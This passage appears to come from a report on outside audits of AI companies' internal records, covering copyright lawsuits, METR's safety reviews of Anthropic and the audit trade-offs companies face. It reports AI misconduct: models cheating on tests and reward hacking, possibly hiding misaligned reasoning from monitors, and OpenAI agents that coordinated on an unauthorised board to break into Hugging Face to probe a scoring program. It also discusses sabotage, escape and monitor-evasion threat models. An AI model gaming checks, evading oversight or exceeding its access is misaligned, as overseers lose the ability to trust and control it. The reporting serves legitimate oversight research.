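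The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about who should search the data. The publishers wanted OpenAI to admit which of their works it had used to train each family of models. OpenAI objected that they were demanding separate answers for nearly 20 million works, or almost 500 million answers. It had told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. After the erasure, the parties spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

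The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI was always able to search the data and had searched it for the publishers' work before the first of them sued. The allegation relies largely on a second interview under oath with an OpenAI witness in April 2026, most of which is blacked out in the public version. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search. Whoever is right, an auditor would do well to ask first which searches the developer has already run and whether it kept the results.

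By September 2026 the publishers were claiming copyright in more than 10.8 million works. Their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of these, or about 58%, in training, according to OpenAI's brief as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI argues there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. Some may never have been in the data, and others may have been in a form that the search missed.

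### What the chats showed

The case also offers a rare comparison between a model's training data and its answers, because the publishers demanded records of ChatGPT's answers to users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The court later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

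OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises the company's brief. That is about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI (2025) had earlier told the court that the publishers conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations might support their claim, which would be 200 to 1,200 of them.

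A model's training data can evidently include millions of articles even though almost none appear word for word in its everyday answers. Someone who read only the chats would have greatly underestimated how much OpenAI had copied. The publishers dispute the sample, though, accusing OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing about 10% of those they had selected. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web.

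Someone who deliberately prompts a model for copied text could find more of it than someone reading ordinary chats. *The New York Times* obtained copied passages by prompting the models and attached examples to its original complaint. OpenAI objects that the newspaper manipulated the prompts and that people don't use ChatGPT in this way. The objection matters little to an auditor, provided that the model wasn't reading the article online at the time. However, prompting wouldn't let the auditor count the articles that the model had trained on but couldn't recite.

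Internal messages added evidence about how OpenAI may have obtained the articles. According to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, staff told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that colleagues had found a "hack" to get around the newspaper's paywall, and he replied "ah nice". In its October brief, OpenAI says it did not bypass paywalls when collecting data. Both could be true, because the published quotation doesn't show that anyone used the hack to gather training data. The quotation comes from the publishers' filing. An auditor would want to read the whole exchange and the collection logs for the same weeks.

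As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on whether OpenAI's copying was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Where the pirated books came from

Two court orders from June 2025 show more clearly what internal records can add to the training data. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup traced how Anthropic built a library of more than seven million pirated books. One of its founders downloaded a collection of 196,640 books in early 2021 and at least five million more from LibGen, a pirate site, in June 2021. Anthropic took at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. Alsup found that the company knew these sources were pirated.

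Anthropic also bought millions of printed books and scanned them. The text of a novel is much the same whether it comes from a scan or a pirate site, so an auditor who found it in the training data might not be able to tell which copy Anthropic had used. The source of the copies affected the outcome of the case. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, a defence in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. But he did not accept that defence for building a permanent library from pirated copies.

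Anthropic had also kept pirated books that it decided not to use for training. Those books had no effect on any model, so questioning the models could not have revealed them, and a search of the final training corpus would have missed them too. The evidence was in download records, stored files, and what staff had written and said about the books.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria described how Meta discussed licences with publishers before turning to LibGen, a library of pirated books. Staff asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about using LibGen, and the company then decided to train on its books. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training, largely because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

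His order also compares these records with the models' output. Even with prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the authors' books, experts could not get more than 50 words from any book. A few dozen words might suggest that a model was trained on a book, but they wouldn't show that Meta got it from LibGen or who approved the decision.

### From copying to dangerous behaviour

These lawsuits show that outsiders can search a leading developer's training data and learn things they would not have learned from the model's answers. They don't show how useful such a search would be for judging whether a model is dangerous. The publishers and authors were searching for exact texts to prove copying, and Thiel had lists of known images. An auditor worried that a model might deceive its users has no such list. A match would also be harder to interpret, because a story about a deceptive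 machine in the training data may have no effect on how the model behaves. The experiments by Egler and colleagues are closer to this problem, because an auditing agent read fine-tuning data to find hidden attacks, but their datasets were tiny by comparison.

Litigants can also force a company to cooperate, whereas an auditor invited by the developer can only ask for cooperation and report what the developer refused. The news publishers had filed at least fourteen motions by July 2026, by their own count, and a judge could order OpenAI to produce records and make a badly prepared witness testify again. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court in another copyright case ordered an AI developer to hand over training data under a confidential security plan.

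In at least one case, a developer's own inspection of training data affected a release. Fortune (2023) reports that Google decided in 2022 not to make its Imagen image generator public after an audit of a LAION dataset used to train it found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. This suggests that inspecting training data can inform a safety decision, though Google could have found some of the same problems by looking at the model's images.

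No outside safety audit of a closed developer's training data appears to have been published. In its 2025 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, METR relied on the companies' answers about training and did not search the data. OpenAI has since agreed to show Apollo Research selected training data, so Apollo may publish the first such findings.

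## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' internal records?

Outside safety reviewers have worked mostly with companies' documents, test results and answers to questions. METR took part in all the reviews described here, most of which were about Anthropic. METR usually agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict on risk but found parts of the argument weak. Private information more often changed METR's confidence in a verdict than the verdict itself. The main exception came in November 2026, when METR disclosed that Anthropic had privately been less sure than it said publicly that it was still below one of its own safety thresholds.

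### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways a model might do this, including poisoning the training data of future models, escaping the company's control and distorting decisions in a major government. The argument relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

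METR reviewed the report between 20 August and 28 October 2025. Besides the checklist answers and the one staff interview, it received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early checkpoint. METR then asked for more detail on several points, including a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early checkpoints and how Anthropic checked its monitors' accuracy. Anthropic shared evidence on both.

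METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning was overconfident. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to think in writing to work out an effective strategy for hiding its motives. METR replied that a complicated plan might need written reasoning, but training could teach a model a simple habit, such as never mentioning a bad goal, without any sign of it in the chain of thought. Anthropic's private answers strengthened this objection by showing that training had put some pressure on the model to keep misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought.

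METR also doubted Anthropic's evidence about reward hacking. During training, mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as the hacks Anthropic detected in the model's code. Anthropic found this reassuring because it expected the mentions to fall faster if the model were learning to hide its hacks. METR didn't think it was obvious which should fall faster.

A reviewer with only public evidence might well have reached the same verdict on Opus 4. A large part of why METR wasn't more worried was the model's limited abilities, which it had already measured in its own tests. But METR's agreement that Opus 4.1 was also low-risk depended on details that Anthropic removed from the public report. The review also improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three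 and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's objections.

### What private answers changed

METR spent about three weeks in February and March 2026 reviewing Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

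METR was less convinced that Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and rated that claim "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. For example, in its own software tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the set-up and the checks for cheating differed between the two models.

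METR marked the places where something Anthropic told it privately had changed its assessment, so readers can see what difference the extra access made.

| METR's question or doubt | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Did any training environment reward seeking power? | Results of additional scans; one scan had failed on 4% of environments, which staff then checked by hand in a basic review | Downgraded the issue from significant to minor |
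| Why did the model refuse less safety research than earlier models? | Information about the cause | Dropped the issue |
| Does the model write down its reasoning when it cheats on impossible tasks? | It generally does | Dropped the issue |
| Could further training make the model better at secret side tasks? | The experiments had flaws, and the model probably performs worse than Anthropic had reported | Worried slightly less about this ability and slightly more about errors in other experiments |
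| Is Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its alignment? | Details of the changes in scale and training | Judged that Opus 4.5's behaviour might not be a strong guide |

Most of these answers favoured Anthropic, as one would expect if it had a good case, but also if it gave fuller answers when they helped it. The second explanation fits the answer about secret side tasks less well, because Anthropic admitted that one of its published experiments was flawed.

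METR wrote that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions overall. Public evidence seems to have mattered more. By the time of the review, people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident in its verdict without that track record.

The review also shows a weakness of asking questions, which is that a reviewer can learn only what the people answering already know. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed the technical error that had let reward code see the chain of thought during the training of Opus 4.6 and other models. METR's review, finished a month earlier, doesn't mention the error, and Anthropic may not have known about it yet. A reviewer who had sampled the inputs to the graders might have found it first.

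### A survey of 16 people

The weakest evidence in the Opus 4.6 report concerned the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff members surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on tools. But METR found in the model's public system card that three of the 16 had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR didn't know how Anthropic had followed up, and thought it might have pressured them.

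The survey was even more important in the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether its models could automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. METR concluded in May 2026 that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

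Arithmetic supports the complaint about size. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had answered independently, there would be about a 5% chance of all of them answering "no" if 17% of the whole staff disagreed (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The more basic problem is that opinions about a model don't measure it. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could replace a researcher. METR's investigation that autumn examined this speedup.

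METR's access made less difference here than one might expect, because an outsider who read the public system card carefully could have noticed the five changed answers and the small sample. METR did have more time and could contact the company, and its criticism carried more weight because METR had also seen some of the private evidence.

### Four companies at once

A review of one model's safety report can miss risks that come from how a company uses all its models together. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public account of the industry. The pilot became the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It covered 16 February to 16 March and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

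METR studied the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly an AI agent operating inside a company without permission and outside its staff's control. It tested the companies' internal models and reviewed private evidence about how each company controlled its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to its posts as copied in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the public report.

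METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. Means is the harm that agents are able to do, which a reviewer can study by testing the models. Motive is why they might try, and the chain of thought gives some evidence of that. Opportunity depends on the company, because a capable and badly motivated agent can do much less damage if it has few permissions and someone reads its logs. An outsider can't check either safeguard by questioning a released model.

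Public evidence alone would also have left out the companies' internal models, which can be more capable than anything on the market. METR said its report noted every case where a company had removed information important to the conclusions, so readers can tell where the published argument is incomplete. The main limitation is the one-month window, since a company can give its agents new permissions at any time.

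### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators had six days on site to find out why, and worked from seven agreed questions. According to their report, published on 26 August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

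The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own systems. It could see that someone had broken in and perhaps what they had opened, but the agents' reasoning and messages to each other were in OpenAI's records.

How to prevent another attack depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted the answers, OpenAI could store them somewhere safer. But if they wanted to learn what the scoring program rewarded, hiding the answers better wouldn't remove their reason to break in. That motive would also suggest that training had made them unusually attentive to how they were scored, which could cause trouble even in tests without an answer key.

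But this conclusion is an interpretation of what the agents did and wrote. The investigators did not query the main model, so they couldn't test their explanation by experiment. One such test would be to put the model in a similar situation many times and explain the scoring rules in half of the runs. If the agents attacked the scoring program much less often when they knew the rules, that would support the investigators' account. If they attacked just as often, the attacks probably had another cause.

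### Too much to read

Six days was also too short for three people to read all the evidence. If each had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files, with no time left for the agents' transcripts. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to read much of the material.

This is a reasonable way to search, but although a person can check the messages an AI reader flags as important, nobody reviews the important ones it misses. The investigators' conclusions could therefore rest entirely on genuine quotations and still be wrong, because the AI reader missed messages that pointed the other way.

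Reviewers can estimate how many relevant messages the AI reader missed by reading a random sample of those it discarded. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing relevant. By the same rule as for clean test results (3 divided by the number of checks), they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the discarded messages were relevant. With nearly 70,000 discarded, that could still be almost 700 messages. This would be good enough to describe what most of the agents were doing, but not to rule out that a handful of them had a different plan.

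An AI model used to read a company's records may overlook the same things as the agents under investigation if it comes from the same family, and in the worst case it might hide what they did. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models to scan its training environments, ideally with people checking their judgements. This advice also makes sense for outside reviewers, but they may find it hard to follow if a company allows only its own models to process its confidential records.

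Reviewers can reduce the reading by asking a narrower question. METR's staff could read the Opus 4.6 report and the answers to their questions without help from AI, because Anthropic had already condensed a huge amount of raw material into a few documents. That made a three-week review possible, but METR had to trust Anthropic's summary. Investigators who use the raw records instead have to trust an AI to read them. The best compromise is probably to start with the summary and check a few of its most important statements against the raw records.

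### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest investigation on this list ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's models were speeding up progress by helping staff build the next models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

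Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR called its supply of information "relatively narrow" and said that Anthropic had denied a small number of requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

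The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica reports that METR's other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this lower figure might arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

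An outsider could have learned some of what METR found from public evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty. But the unreleased models also help to show whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single leap with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. METR had scores for three later internal models, which finished training between July and October, and those scores continued the steeper trend.

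The internal data mattered even more for explaining the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it could hardly have established this without Anthropic's compute figures. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 90% increase is 72 percentage points, so without AI Anthropic would have been progressing only about 18% faster than before. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and readers can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

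In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort, and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run and staff do the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

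METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter review might have reported one of its earlier views.

METR also gave two reasons its main estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. Both problems would remain even if METR had seen every document in the company.

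### One report in two versions

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

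METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

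The public statement wasn't false, because Anthropic's best estimate was below the threshold of two. But a reader would reasonably have thought the company was some distance from the threshold, when its estimate was almost there and its uncertainty range extended past it. METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

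In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which they thought it plausible the models had already crossed. After reading her colleagues' work, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

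More data might not settle the disagreement. An estimate of 1.97 is practically the same as two, and METR's interval for October extends from well below two to well above it. A company that has to act only when it believes it has passed a threshold can wait for strong evidence, and by then it may be far past the threshold. If it had to act once a crossing was plausible, it would have prepared for this one by July. The public learned from METR's access that this policy question had become urgent, though the access couldn't resolve it.

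Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he didn't dispute its main estimate. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including the company's position in relation to its safety policy.

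### What the reviewers have not covered

Other parts of the August report received less scrutiny. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR, but they worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't easily find errors in the facts it starts from.

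METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover its section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considers the most serious. In that section, Anthropic said that for about eleven months, until April 2026, it had run conversations with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor testing the public service would probably have found the filters working normally. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the lapse by questioning the model, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

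METR staff have also tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. They worked with Redwood Research on the OpenAI tests.

METR does not appear to have published findings yet on the security incidents that involved Anthropic's own models. Its public list of updates contained no such report on 23 November 2026, though the list also leaves out some of METR's longer reports, including the one on Hugging Face. The Indian Express describes METR's inquiry into the year's hacking incidents as separate from the November assessment.

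## What do companies stand to lose by opening their records?

METR's full report on AI acceleration at Anthropic ran to about 100 pages, according to a METR post reproduced by ETV Bharat, and Anthropic redacted much of it before publication. Companies have several reasons to withhold records from auditors or from readers of their reports. Rivals could copy their methods, hackers could get in through the auditor, users' conversations could leak, a court could obtain damaging documents, and audits take up staff time. These reasons apply to some records much more than others. Wanting to protect a model's architecture, for example, is not a reason to withhold the results of its safety tests.

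### Trade secrets

Much of what makes a training run succeed is easy to remember. An evaluator who learned that a company had spent three months on a technique and given up could save a rival three months without copying any files. Reuters, citing people familiar with the companies' negotiations, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about evaluators taking such knowledge to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and stopping anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

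Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main American federal law on the subject, a trade secret must have economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't easily work it out by legitimate means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies can still share secrets with employees and suppliers who have promised to keep them, and routinely do. Showing a data mixture to an auditor on the same terms need not end its protection, though posting it on a website would. If the auditor's duty of confidentiality runs out after two years, however, the company may struggle to argue later that it protected the secret.

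But a lawsuit is a weak remedy when an auditor remembers a secret and takes it to a rival. The company would have to prove that the rival got the idea from the auditor rather than independently, and by then the rival would already be using it. The Act also doesn't let a court stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

Companies already risk losing know-how through their own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where most agreements not to work for a competitor are void, so a researcher can leave one company and join the other the following week. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that employees may be more likely than auditors to spread know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. They gave no figures, and they doubted that companies could motivate auditors to follow the rules as well as they motivate employees, unless the law helped.

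An auditor who visits several companies can compare secrets that few employees would ever see together. Banning auditors from working at two companies at once would reduce this risk, but it would make some audits harder. METR's 2026 pilot covered four companies in the same month, and a strict ban would have required a separate team for each. Having an employee watch the auditors is another safeguard, but it could make other staff less willing to tell the auditors about problems.

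The trade-secret objection is strongest for architecture, data mixtures, training code and lists of failed experiments. It is much weaker for incident notes or a record of who approved a release, because a rival couldn't use them to build a better model. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Even if Google is right about performance, such tests can't show whether graders saw a model's chain of thought.

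In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the security risks of showing different materials to an outside evaluator. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support, after consulting 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without access to the material. "Medium" means access would help significantly but wouldn't be the main cause of an attack.

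| Material | Stealing the model | Learning enough to build a similar one | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Weights and other internals (read-only) | High | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings support treating test results differently from training data. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data among the least risky materials to share overall. They rate training data "high" because a developer's methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques amount to a blueprint. This reason mostly concerns records of methods, and it would apply less to an auditor who only searched the training text for test questions. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

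### Helping rivals go faster

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions in METR's November report: the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The second harm could reach people with no stake in Anthropic if faster AI research leaves less time for safety work. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor wouldn't prevent that harm, because it would come from the published report.

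This objection applies to publishing records, though, not to giving reviewers access. Anthropic did show METR sensitive data, and McCandlish argued that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. The objection also covers only records that would help another developer, such as how a company uses AI to run its experiments. A count of how often a model cheated on tests would hardly help a rival train its models faster. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, the company had the right to redact their review but removed nothing. Their review was fairly brief, however, and may have contained few secrets.

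Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would remove much the same information whether it cared only about keeping its lead over competitors or only about slowing down a dangerous race, so readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A promise to publish the redacted passages later would help to show that safety was the main concern, because describing a technique no longer speeds up the leading developers once they have all adopted it.

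### Security

Each auditor with access is another person whose password a hacker could steal. Suppose everyone who can open a file has a 1% chance of having their password stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If ten employees can open it, the chance that at least one password is stolen is about 10%. Adding six auditors raises this to about 15%. If 1,000 employees can already open the file, at least one stolen password is almost certain, and six more people make practically no difference. The security objection to auditor access is therefore strongest for records that a company restricts to a few of its own staff.

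Records could also leak from auditors' own computers if auditors keep copies there. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

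The companies' own defences also fail. Hurel and colleagues describe a former Google employee who faced charges of stealing information about the company's data centres for training AI. A contractor for Anthropic kept guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning in a folder that anyone could open. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents before the Hugging Face attack. METR's tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed new weaknesses, so outsiders can also improve a company's security.

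The closest precedent for a leak through outside reviewers is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone published the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak exposed the model's weights, which let anyone run it, but not its training records. Hurel and colleagues don't describe a case of a safety auditor leaking a developer's internal records. But they note that no comprehensive system exists for reporting such incidents, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

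Some test material is sensitive even though it contains no trade secrets. A file of successful jailbreaks would be useful to an attacker until the developer fixed the weaknesses, and a set of questions about making a pathogen might be dangerous for much longer. At first, the auditor may need only the scores and a description of the test. For other records, a company can reduce the risk by keeping them on its own machines. Gomez and colleagues discuss another option, using an internal audit team, which they expect to expose less information than hiring an outside firm but to raise more doubts about independence.

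### Personal and customer data

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products, and few of them expect an auditor to read those conversations. Business customers may have contracts that limit who can see their data. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because details such as a rare disease in a small town can identify the patient. Software that removes names also misses some. If a million conversations each contain one name and the software catches 99.9% of them, 1,000 names remain.

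Privacy concerns apply to records of how people use a model, data customers supplied for fine-tuning, and training examples taken from real conversations. They also apply to parts of the pretraining corpus, since the web contains personal documents like those researchers found in CommonPool. They don't normally apply to grader code, run configurations or the results of staff-written tests. For example, an auditor could check, without seeing anything a customer had typed, whether a faulty grader was given the chain of thought in made-up office tasks.

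Sharing records is harder when a model misbehaves while working for a customer, because the transcript may be the best evidence of what happened and may also contain the customer's files throughout. European data-protection law requires organisations to use no more personal data than their purpose needs, so a small sample chosen for a specific question would be easier to justify than an entire archive. The company could also ask the affected customers for permission. The problem is smaller if the failure happened during the company's own use of the model, as with Claude Mythos Preview's risky workarounds, because most of the information is about the company itself.

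An agreement METR and Anthropic reached in October 2026 lets Anthropic remove customer data from METR's published reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This keeps the data from METR's readers but doesn't address whether METR's staff should see it.

### Legal exposure

A memo in which an engineer warns that a model is unsafe would be useful to an auditor, and even more useful to someone suing the company after an accident. The company's lawyers have reason to fear that an auditor will describe such a memo in a report, and that future opponents will then know to request it. They may also advise staff to put less in writing, which would leave later auditors with less evidence.

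American law protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice, but a client who voluntarily shows them to an outsider generally loses that protection. In 1997, a federal appeals court ruled that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had lost it for documents it had shown to a Defense Department audit agency, and so couldn't withhold them from the tax authorities. A separate protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit is harder to lose. In 2010, another appeals court ruled that Dow Chemical had kept this protection after showing such documents to Deloitte, its financial auditor, because Deloitte was not a likely opponent in court and had a duty of confidentiality. An AI company couldn't be sure whether a court would still protect documents it had shown to METR.

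Attorney-client privilege doesn't protect most of the records that safety auditors want. Training logs and engineers' discussions of failed tests aren't legal advice, so a court can order a company to produce them whether or not an auditor has seen them. The newspapers suing OpenAI obtained internal messages without an auditor's help. The privilege covers what a client told a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so an engineer can tell an auditor what a test found even if a lawyer's memo about the test stays private.

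The auditor's own notes and conclusions are a more serious concern, because they are new documents that may show the company knew about a danger. If the company then fixed the problem, the same documents could help it argue that it acted responsibly. If it did nothing, its fear of the audit was well founded, but the public has little reason to sympathise.

Companies could also misuse legal protection by having lawyers run their safety reviews and then calling the results privileged. An auditor could ask for a list of every document withheld as privileged, with its date, author and general subject, as courts commonly require in lawsuits. If all the records of one decision were on the list, the auditor could at least report that.

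### Cost and delay

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a leading AI developer's major releases came about 110 days apart. METR's recent investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about 70% of that interval. A company that had to wait for an audit of this length before every release would lose ground to competitors that didn't.

The cost depends heavily on what the auditor examines. Gomez and colleagues, in their study of internal audits, rate work on the model itself as high in both cost and disruption, because it needs scarce specialists and may require staff to repeat tests just before a release. They rate reviews of who makes decisions and how staff raise concerns as low in both. Repeating segments of a training run or searching hundreds of terabytes of text would also be expensive for an outside auditor, while handing over existing emails and test results should cost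 much less. An audit also need not delay a release. For example, people had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on it.

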